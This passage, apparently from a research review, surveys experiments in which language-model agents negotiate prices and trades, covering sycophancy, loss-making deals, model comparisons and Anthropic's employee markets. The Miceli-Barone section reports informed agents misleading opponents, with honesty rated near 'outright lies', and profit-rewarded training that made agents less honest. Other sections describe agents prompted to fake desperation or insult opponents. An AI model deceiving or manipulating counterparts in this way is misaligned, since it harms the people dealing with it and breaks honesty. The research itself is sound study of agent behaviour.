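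Models have recognisable styles under fixed conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that patterns of offers differed much more between models than they did for a single model across types of opponent. All of their agents worked under the same rules and equivalent prompts, so these styles may not persist if either changes. For example, GPT-4o-mini typically sold the house to a copy of itself at its own reservation price, but in TERMS-Bench it failed to reach nearly half of the deals that would have benefited both sides.

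## How a counterpart can take advantage

Suppose Ben tells Anna that he has just lost his job and begs her to sell him the bicycle for $120. He loses nothing by saying this, and it may not be true. Economists call such messages cheap talk. A bargainer who cares only about money should respond to them only if they contain believable information, such as how much the other side can pay or whether it is ready to walk away. An agent that lowers its price for anyone who begs will lose money to every opponent who discovers the habit.

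### Begging and insults

Bianchi and colleagues tested two such tactics in their NegotiationArena games, with GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) playing both sides. Player 1 always had ordinary instructions. Player 2 either had the same instructions, was also told to fake desperation and beg, or was also told to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Each version of Player 2 played 80 games of each type. Bianchi and colleagues report that begging could raise Player 2's payoff by 20%. When the players divided $100, the ordinary Player 2 almost never got more than half, while the insulting version did in 82% of the games that one side won.

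That percentage leaves out equal splits and failed negotiations. The insults caused enough failures to cancel out the better terms, so the insulting agent averaged about $49, roughly the same as the ordinary one. Player 1 may have been right to give way, since an insulting opponent might well refuse a reasonable offer and leave both players with nothing. Begging carries no such threat, and it gives no information about the money, since both players know there is $100 to divide.

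Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave copies of GPT-4-turbo different personalities by listing character traits in their prompts. Each agent was high or low on one of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as openness or agreeableness. Pairs of agents had six rounds to divide $100 and got nothing if they failed. When an agent with low agreeableness reached a deal with a highly agreeable one, it took $67 on average if it made the first offer and $59 if it did not. The highly agreeable agent did not do better than any personality it faced.

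Yet agreeable agents earned more across all their games, because they reached more deals. Only 64.3% of the $100 games ended in agreement, and the disagreeable agent never reached a deal with a copy of itself. An agent that gets $63 per deal has to close about 79% of its negotiations to earn as much as one that always settles for $50. The disagreeable agent's advantage was also much smaller when the two sides divided apples, bananas and crepes that they valued differently, since both could gain by trading.

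Some agents protected themselves from exploitation by refusing final offers. The player who responds first in Noh and Chang's games also makes the final offer, so in theory it should get $99 of the $100. But in the games with fruit and crepes, agents refused the final offer in about half of the 130 games that reached one. Refusing cost them money, but an opponent who expects a refusal has less reason to demand nearly everything.

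Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 that are now obsolete. In Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench, newer models also responded to the other side's manner, although the opponents there did not beg or insult. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most affected, even though it was the best model overall.

### Sycophancy as an explanation

Agents may give way to friendly or insistent opponents because their training rewarded agreeableness. Developers usually train chat models to produce answers that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic.

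The habit could carry over to bargaining because the opponent often takes the user's place in the conversation. In the code from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), for example, each agent receives the other's messages in the format normally used for user messages. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that an agent trained to be agreeable may concede too early or accept the other side's framing because of that training rather than poor reasoning. Excessive helpfulness might also explain why some sellers in Shah and colleagues' house sale revealed their reservation prices.

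Albayaydh and Zhao did not test this explanation. They had two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other valued them the opposite way. In free conversation, the completed deals created 75% and 76% of the greatest possible total value. Halving both goods would produce 75%, but so would giving one agent 70 units of each. The score measures whether the agents traded one good for the other, not whether one of them conceded too much.

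A convincing test would compare versions of a model that differ only in how agreeable their training made them, each bargaining against the same fixed program. If sycophancy causes concessions, the more agreeable versions should concede more, and the gap should widen when the program adds flattery or insistence to the same offers. The versions would also need to be equally good at calculating their own profit, because a model can also accept a bad offer by miscalculating.

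Researchers disagree about which stage of training such a test should vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through successive versions of openly published models and finds that it arises mainly in the two stages before preference training.

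*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. How often a model changes its answer under pressure depends on how strongly the user's claim affects it and how firmly it held the answer initially. Later stages of training mostly change the second. Measures of concession in bargaining have the same problem. If an agent drops its price after a complaint, the complaint may have persuaded it, or it may have been about to drop the price anyway. Sending the same offer with and without the complaint would help distinguish these cases.

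Liang and Xu argue that a uniform effect of RLHF cannot explain their results. Buyers did far better among Alibaba's models than among OpenAI's, whereas a shared tendency to favor buyers should have pushed every company's models in the same direction. This is a good argument against a uniform effect, but RLHF's effects could still vary by company, since developers use different data and different criteria for rewarding answers.

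The link between sycophancy and concessions is still mostly an inference from two separate observations: models agree too readily with users, and agents often give away surplus. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the link when they compared informative and noncommittal messages, but they did not vary how the models were trained.

### Deals that lose money

Early models often broke limits they had just set. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues had agents write private notes before each message about which terms they would accept. The scores imply that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 offered worse terms than their own notes allowed about 9% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's chat-bison about 21%. Those offers could reduce an agent's gain but not cause a loss, because failing to agree was worth zero and every possible agreement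 was worth at least that much.

In one of Bianchi and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4 buyer responded to the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of negotiations. The buyer's reservation price was about ten times the seller's cost, so the opening price was far below what it could pay. With a reservation price in the normal range, the buyer did this in 11% of negotiations. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting the seller in the middle as a requirement, even when the middle was above the asking price.

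Liang and Xu instructed agents negotiating supply contracts to reject any deal that would lose money, but the three baseline models made such deals in 19.2% of their negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the mid-tier models and zero for the flagships. Most of the losing deals came from the two models that do not reason privately before answering.

| Models playing against themselves | Reasoning model | Loss-making deals |
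|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 20.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Yes | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | Yes | 0% |

Buyers lost money in 5.1% of all negotiations and sellers in 1.4%, probably because the buyer's calculation is harder. A seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 per unit, while a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell. When demand is low, a buyer that orders 40 units to sell at a retail price of $60 has an expected revenue of about $2,160, not $2,400, because demand varies around 40 and the buyer cannot sell more than it ordered or return what is left over. If it agrees to pay $2,300, it should expect to lose $140. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue.

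The table cannot show that reasoning prevents losses, because the two models without it are also the oldest. But GPT-4o-mini in TERMS-Bench and GPT-4.1 against o3 also made deals at a loss, and neither model reasons privately before answering.

When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, one side still lost money in three of the 1,440 deals. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, although it had made no such deals against itself. Loss-making deals have nearly disappeared among stronger models, and an ordinary program could catch most of the rest by calculating each side's profit before the agent accepts.

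### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that never accepts a loss can still give away most of the surplus. Davidson and colleagues also asked their agents what the other side would accept, then checked whether the next offer was more generous than that. The scores imply that GPT-4 offered more than it thought necessary about 8% of the time, and chat-bison 39%.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) studied the problem in newer models. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model, the warranty and the delivery date. The researchers gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller that knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior, for example, can agree to provide one in exchange for a higher price.

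Each row of the table shows results from 100 negotiations between copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A side scores 0 if its outcome is no better than walking away, and 1 if it gets its best possible outcome.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
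| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, while the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Still, nothing suggests that the information helped the seller. Results with DeepSeek-R1 were much the same, with buyers gaining 0.070 and sellers losing 0.016.

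The agents whose prompts listed the other side's priorities understood those lists. By the middle of a negotiation, more than about 70% of their statements about those priorities were correct. This partly measures reading comprehension, but agents without a list also did better than chance.

To see whether agents got anything in return for their concessions, Cosentino and colleagues looked at turns in which an agent moved toward what it believed the other side wanted. They then calculated its gain on its own K highest priorities:

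g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θk) · Δk

θk is the weight of a priority in the agent's payoff, and Δk is how far the agent's new offer moves on that priority. The gain is positive when the offer moves in the agent's favor on average. The gain was usually near zero or negative, and the informed side tended to have the worst results. A value near zero is hard to interpret because the formula leaves out the size of the weights, so a sensible exchange of one priority for another can average out to zero. Negative values are better evidence that agents were giving things away.

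In the final contracts, when the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got prices that differed by less than $1,000 from those of sellers who did not, on cars that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Final prices depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about the price.

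The prompts may have encouraged some of this generosity. They described reaching a deal as important, advised agents to consider reasonable offers seriously, and told them to converge from turn 16. But the informed agents also had advice on how to exploit the list, including an instruction never to give away for free anything the other side valued, yet informed sellers often did so.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down something to give up and something to demand in return before every offer. This did not bring contracts measurably closer to the best possible ones, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% among informed Qwen3-235B agents. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's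 reply reversed the buyer's request and did not address the down payment.

These results fit the sycophancy hypothesis only in part. With both models, sellers accommodated the other side, as the hypothesis suggests. But Qwen3-235B buyers tended to move away from what they thought the seller wanted, though general sycophancy should have affected them too. Perhaps playing a seller brings out behavior learned from customer service examples, but Cosentino and colleagues did not test this.

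### When ignorance pays

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar failure when the information concerned the other side's reservation price. Two copies of a model bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides submitted an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each agent knew either the other's exact reservation price or only the range it came from.

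In all five models, the uninformed side took most of the surplus, even though in theory a side that knows exactly how far the other can go should be able to take most of it. Each figure below is an average over 80 negotiations, with failed ones counted as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share when both knew | Buyer's share when only the seller knew | Seller's share when only the buyer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
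| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

When both sides knew both reservation prices, average prices differed from an equal split by at most 7% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the equal split as their benchmark, following Nash, but agents that halved the surplus out of habit would also meet it. Any price between the two reservation prices can also be an equilibrium in this game, because once the offers match, neither side gains by changing its offer alone.

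Anchoring could explain why the uninformed side did better. Suppose the seller of a bag of rice will accept no less than $1.80 and the buyer will pay no more than $2.60. A seller who knows both limits may consider $2.20 fair and ask for about that much. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 may open at $1.30. If both then concede at the same pace, they will settle well below $2.20. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also conclude that informed agents conceded toward extreme offers from uninformed ones.

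Deng and colleagues' earlier experiment with Gemini 1.0 Ultra suggests the opposite, since sellers lost their advantage when they no longer knew the buyer's limit. Those agents took turns making offers, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that preliminary runs with alternating offers gave results similar to their main ones. The difference may therefore have more to do with the models or prompts than with the order of offers.

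The informed agents tried to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2, which saw both true reservation prices, rated their honesty between 1.01 and 1.26 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29, called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents scored 2.25 to 2.69 for credulity, slightly on the trusting side of the scale. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say at one point that credulity led the uninformed side to make costly concessions, but in their results that side got the better price, so an agent can apparently believe a misleading message and still hold out for a good deal.

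Newer models were not clearly better at using what they knew. GPT-5.5 kept 41% of the surplus as an informed seller and 33% as an informed buyer, compared with 33% and 37% for GPT-5.2. Unlike loss-making deals, this weakness shows no sign of disappearing as models improve.

Training an agent on profit can make it use the information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's private reasoning and trained the model by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. Against an untrained copy, the informed buyer moved the average price in its favor by about 45% of the surplus, and the informed seller by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The trained buyer and seller also became less honest.

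With the more effective method, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price. Under the rules, this could happen only if the buyer agreed to pay more than its own limit. The buyer was a small model without private reasoning, the type that made most of the loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's experiment. Stronger models might not have accepted such prices.

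## Differences between models and who gains from them

People who let an agent bargain for them have to choose which model it runs on. A more capable model might get a larger share by patiently waiting for better offers. It might also open with a higher demand, find better trading partners or make fewer mistakes, none of which requires patience. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the length of a single negotiation, because both sides spend the same number of rounds in it, so they have to compare different pairings of models.

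### A market for used belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees of its San Francisco office (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agents should negotiate, and their answers shaped the agents' instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking with the employees.

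Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Goods changed hands in only one market, an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

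To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the item, Anthropic compared sales of the same item by different models, using all 782 deals from the four markets. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Both differences are statistically significant, and each is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. In the mixed markets, Opus users also completed about two more deals than Haiku users.

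The price differences may overstate how well Opus bargained. Anthropic randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets, but the agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably in part because the two averages cover different items.

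Anthropic's examples suggest that Opus gained more from its asking prices than from waiting, though Anthropic reported no figures on how long the agents held out. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. In one negotiation over the bike between two Opus agents, the seller suggested $75, the buyer offered $55, the seller proposed splitting the difference, and the buyer agreed immediately. Anthropic chose these examples, so they may not be typical.

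If both sides switch to the stronger model, their gains in price largely cancel out. By Anthropic's estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus as both buyer and seller would raise the price by only 23 cents. The additional deals could benefit everyone if they would not otherwise have happened. However, the estimate of two more deals compares Opus and Haiku users in the same markets, where Opus agents may simply have reached some buyers and sellers before Haiku agents did.

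Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), employees gave deals by Opus agents an average fairness rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, complaints from buyers and sellers using Haiku would cancel out in the average, so the near-identical ratings are weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion.

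The rest of the survey is also inconclusive. Opus users rated their satisfaction about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which was not a statistically significant difference. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant.

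Instructions to bargain aggressively had little measurable effect. Sellers who wanted aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted aggressive agents did not pay less. Since the employees chose their own style, those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in ways that Anthropic did not account for.

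Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found gaps between models in simulated consumer purchases. Some buyers also exceeded their budgets, and some talks stalled. Anthropic says its results are similar to their conclusions about model size.

### Swapping books

Anthropic followed this with *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment in which no money changed hands. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then tried to trade for a book the employee would enjoy. Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

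The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help ensure that everybody got a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but their outcome scores were only 0.02 points lower on average. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku, so the choice of model made about six times as much difference as the instructions.

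An agent could score well and still bring home a book that its owner did not want. According to Clubic, the scores came from Claude's ranking of the books. When Anthropic checked the agents' rankings against the employees' own, they agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and that the trading itself went well.

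Both experiments used only Anthropic's models and staff, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model is worth choosing. The traders were also coworkers, and one employee in *Project Deal* asked for an agent that would seem nice and not like a haggler, because it would be dealing with colleagues. People trading with strangers might use their agents more aggressively, which could widen or narrow the gap between models.

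Access to the stronger models may also be unequal. Clubic reports that OpenAI limits its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, to subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans. Michelle Vaccaro, a negotiation researcher at Harvard Business School, sees agents as an opportunity for people who could never afford a negotiator. But she warns that agents could widen inequalities in bargaining power if wealthier people get the best ones first.

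### A stronger and a weaker model from OpenAI

Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 and the smaller, weaker GPT-5-mini in supply negotiations with fixed rules. Each model bargained against a copy of itself and against the other, and the agents could not choose their trading partners.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
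| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | about 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The third figure is an estimate based on Liang and Xu's statement that swapping the two models' roles as buyer and seller changed the split by roughly 17 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles and against both opponents. As a buyer, it got about 10 points more than GPT-5-mini when the seller was GPT-5-mini, and 2.7 points more when the seller was GPT-5.2. The 2.7-point difference may be due to chance, since each pairing had about 240 negotiations and individual results varied widely. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got about 14 points more than GPT-5-mini when the buyer was GPT-5.2, and 7 points more when the buyer was GPT-5-mini.

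Both sides therefore have a reason to choose GPT-5.2, whichever model the other uses. But when both use it, the buyer's share is 37.9%, only four points lower than when both use GPT-5-mini. As in Anthropic's market, most of the stronger model's advantage disappears when the other side has it too.

GPT-5.2's advantage does not seem to come from negotiating longer. It averaged 2.68 rounds against itself, the fewest of the three flagship models. More reasoning also made its negotiations shorter without significantly changing the split.

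### More surplus, but later deals

A more capable model could also benefit its user by increasing the surplus, even if it takes the same percentage of it. Liang and Xu argue that this is the main effect of capability. The table shows their self-play results by tier, with one model per company in each tier.

| Tier | Rounds | Surplus created, % of maximum | Surplus after discounting, % of maximum |
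|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The flagship models created the most surplus before discounting, but they took the longest to agree. After discounting for delay, they did no better than the baseline models. If more capable models behaved more like the patient bargainers in the theory, they should have agreed sooner.

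Liang and Xu interpret the additional rounds as a search for better contracts, in which capable agents make and reject proposals instead of settling on a rough first offer. This may be true of some models, but finding a good contract did not always take a long search. Google's baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, created 98.7% of the possible surplus in an average of 2.45 rounds, and 79.3% was left after discounting, more than for any flagship model.

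Most of the baseline tier's shortfall came from the two models that do not reason privately before answering. GPT-4o-mini created 84.6% of the possible surplus and Qwen2.5-14B created 89.8%. These two also made most of the loss-making deals. The difference between tiers may reflect private reasoning as much as general capability. Liang and Xu based the tiers on each company's product range and model generations, not on a separate test of bargaining ability.

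### Models from different companies

A model's tier poorly predicted how buyers and sellers divided the surplus. When models played against themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus among OpenAI's models, 50% among Google's and 70% among Alibaba's Qwen models. In equilibrium, buyers would average 45% across the same four patience settings.

Liang and Xu found the same order when agents could exchange only numbers, without written messages, and again when the prompts left out the discount factors. Without messages, though, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played itself, while results for Google's flagship and mid-tier models shifted in the seller's favor.

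Liang and Xu attribute the differences to the models' makers, suggesting that each company's models bargain in a characteristic way. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's three models were very similar, with buyers' shares between 38% and 42%, and Google's ranged from 44% to 54%. But Alibaba's Qwen models ranged from 53% to 91%, a spread wider than the 30-point gap between the Alibaba and OpenAI averages. Without Qwen3-Max, the Qwen models averaged about 60%. With only three models per company, one unusual model can greatly change the average.

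Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was also the weakest seller when the three flagships played one another, keeping 27% of the surplus in that role while Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. For each pair of companies, switching which company's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as the largest effect of swapping GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

Despite these results, Qwen3-Max was not necessarily a weak negotiator in general. Its self-play negotiations created 98.7% of the possible surplus, slightly more than GPT-5.2's. It may also have been an unusually tough buyer. When Qwen3-Max was the seller, a copy of itself took 91% of the surplus as the buyer, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro took an average of 73%. Or two copies of Qwen3-Max may have tended to settle on the same price because both treated similar prices as reasonable.

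Qwen3-Max's self-play negotiations were the longest of any model's, averaging 3.75 rounds, but the extra time did not help it as a seller. Its sellers got far less than those of GPT-5.2, whose negotiations ended about one round sooner.

Liang and Xu say their results qualify those of *Project Deal*, because a more capable model's advantage did not carry over to opponents from other companies. The two experiments are compatible, since Anthropic compared only its own models, and Liang and Xu also found that GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini. A buyer who replaces Haiku with Opus may reasonably expect somewhat better prices. Someone choosing between models from different companies would need to know how each performs as a buyer or seller, which general capability rankings do not show.

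### Language models against negotiating programs

A language model may also have to bargain with software built specifically for negotiation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) had nine such programs compete in a simulated freight market, then entered nine language models under the same rules. Shippers paid carriers to transport goods, and each shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, for up to 12 turns. Carriers could lower their price but never raise it, while shippers could raise their offer but never lower it. An illegal offer ended the negotiation without a deal.

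After shippers and carriers had agreed on prices, a standard matching procedure, the Gale–Shapley algorithm, used those prices to pair them. It ranked cheaper carriers higher for shippers and higher-paying shippers higher for carriers. An unmatched agent earned nothing, even if it had negotiated an excellent price. Holding out was therefore riskier than in a negotiation between only two parties, because the other side could choose someone else.

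This competition hurt one program that had been trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it beat all eight rival programs when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell from 62% to 16%. Its way of bargaining earned more when the other side had few alternatives, but often left it without a partner when it had to compete. Another version, trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91% in every market. As a shipper, however, it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three market conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced these low earnings to a mismatch between the data it received in training and in the tournament.

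The programs handled the decision to wait in different ways. Some compared the value of closing a deal immediately with the value of continuing. The simplest used a threshold for accepting offers that fell as its turns ran out:

threshold = floor + (target − floor) · (1 − t/T)^γ

For a carrier, the target is the price it hopes for and the floor is slightly above the lowest price it may accept. T is the number of turns available to its side, t is how many of them have passed, and γ is greater than 1. Under this formula, the threshold falls quickly at first and slowly near the end, the reverse of what the paper describes. If γ is 2, the threshold has already dropped three quarters of the way to the floor halfway through the negotiation. A program that held out until near the deadline would need a γ below 1.

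The language models, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, lost to the two strongest programs by a statistically significant margin in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One program calculated which price had the best expected result, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger strategy's offers.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest raw profit of all 12 participants on the shipper side, although its lead was not statistically significant. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a partner in only 2.5% of cases, because its answers took longer than the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. That result reflects the hardware and time limit more than the model's bargaining, and it might have done much better on faster hardware.

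The tournament also cannot show how the strongest current models would do, because the researchers used models small enough to run on that workstation. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 easily outperformed simple programs that conceded at a fixed rate. The freight tournament's best programs were more sophisticated, but its language models were weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. Neither experiment had a frontier model negotiate with a program as sophisticated as the freight tournament's best.

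Rankings of negotiating agents may also depend on how researchers score them. Abdelnabi and colleagues found a large gap between generations of language models on an earlier benchmark of games with several issues and adjustable difficulty. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a 2026 reproduction which found that ranking models on that benchmark is less objective than it first appears. In Liang and Xu's results, Qwen3-Max created nearly as much surplus as the best of their nine models, but it came last once they accounted for losses from delay, with 50.8% of the possible surplus left.

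## Language models compared with people, and bargaining against them

Some researchers have people and language models play the same bargaining game in separate groups and compare the results. Others have people bargain directly against a model. Only the second design can show whether a model bargains firmly against a person, because a model that concedes easily may still do well against equally accommodating copies of itself.

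### A trading game in separate groups

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the first design to compare 216 people with language models in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as four green chips for five red ones. The other two players each accept or refuse, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals, three from each player. Players can't send messages, and a trade is worth as much in the last turn as in the first.

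The people played two games each and received their gains from one game in cash. Groups of models then played from the same starting positions. The main models were the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qian and colleagues also wrote a program, which they call a Bayesian agent, to play the game. It estimated the other players' values, updated its estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It accepted any trade that left it better off.

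The table shows each group's total gain as a percentage of the most the three players could have gained without leaving anyone worse off than at the start.

| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o are not statistically significant. The players would have needed to know one another's values to reach 100%, so even very good bargainers would normally fall short.

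### Equal totals from different offers

GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals with very different proposals. The next table gives averages for the three-color game. A ratio above 1 means the proposer offered more chips than it asked for.

| Proposer | Proposer's gain, accepted offers | Proposer's gain, other offers | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted offers | Chips offered per chip requested, other offers |
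|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian program | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

When GPT-4o's offers were accepted, it typically gave nearly two chips for each one it received, and it gained about a third as much as a human proposer. Qian and colleagues report, without giving percentages, that other models usually accepted such offers, while people refused one another's offers more often.

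The total doesn't show this difference, because it is the same no matter who gets the gain from a trade. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.80 to Anna and $0.30 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If Ben gives Anna five red chips, the trade creates $2.50, however many green chips she gives him in return. If she gives four, she gains $2.00 and he gains $0.50. If she gives seven, she gains $0.50 and he gains $2.00. Since all players take turns proposing, a generous player in a generous group gets back as a responder much of what it gives away as a proposer. Against less generous players, it wouldn't get that money back.

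Qian and colleagues interpret people's roughly one-for-one offers as reflecting a fairness norm, though trading equal numbers of chips doesn't necessarily produce equal gains. If Anna trades five green chips for Ben's five red ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $1.00. The players could see how many chips everyone had but not what the chips were worth to others, so they could check only whether the numbers were equal. Their one-for-one offers resemble the habit of splitting the difference on eBay.

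The models may not have intended to be as generous as their offers suggest. When responding to an offer, both people and models saw exactly how it would affect their holdings. Before submitting a proposal, however, only people saw what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models' prompts listed the value of each chip but left them to calculate the total. In the two-color game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on its successful proposals, even though it was instructed not to propose trades that lost money. Arithmetic mistakes seem a better explanation for such losses than a cautious strategy.

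The Bayesian program earned the most by making demanding offers, even though they were often refused. Each refusal lost it only a turn. It also assumed that the other players would accept any trade that benefited them, which was always true because it played only against copies of itself. People sometimes refuse profitable offers that seem unfair, so the program might do worse against them.

About 90% of the proposals from two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, swapped one chip for another, which left almost no gain for anyone. Their trades were as even as people's in the number of chips exchanged but captured much less of the available surplus.

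Qian and colleagues also looked for trades that players later had reason to regret. In one example, a player gave nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, a trade worth $2.00 to the first player, who had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often traded its chips early and then could not take a better offer. These trades are the closest the experiment comes to a test of patience, since holding on to chips had no direct penalty. But they are weak evidence of impatience, because a player could not know that a better offer was coming, and people also missed many good trades.

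### Business students and models negotiating the same job

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used both designs, with cases adapted from business school courses. The human negotiators were students finishing an MBA negotiation course at an elite American university. In one exercise, 23 pairs of students negotiated a short-term consulting job, and each of 13 models negotiated the same job against a copy of itself 20 times.

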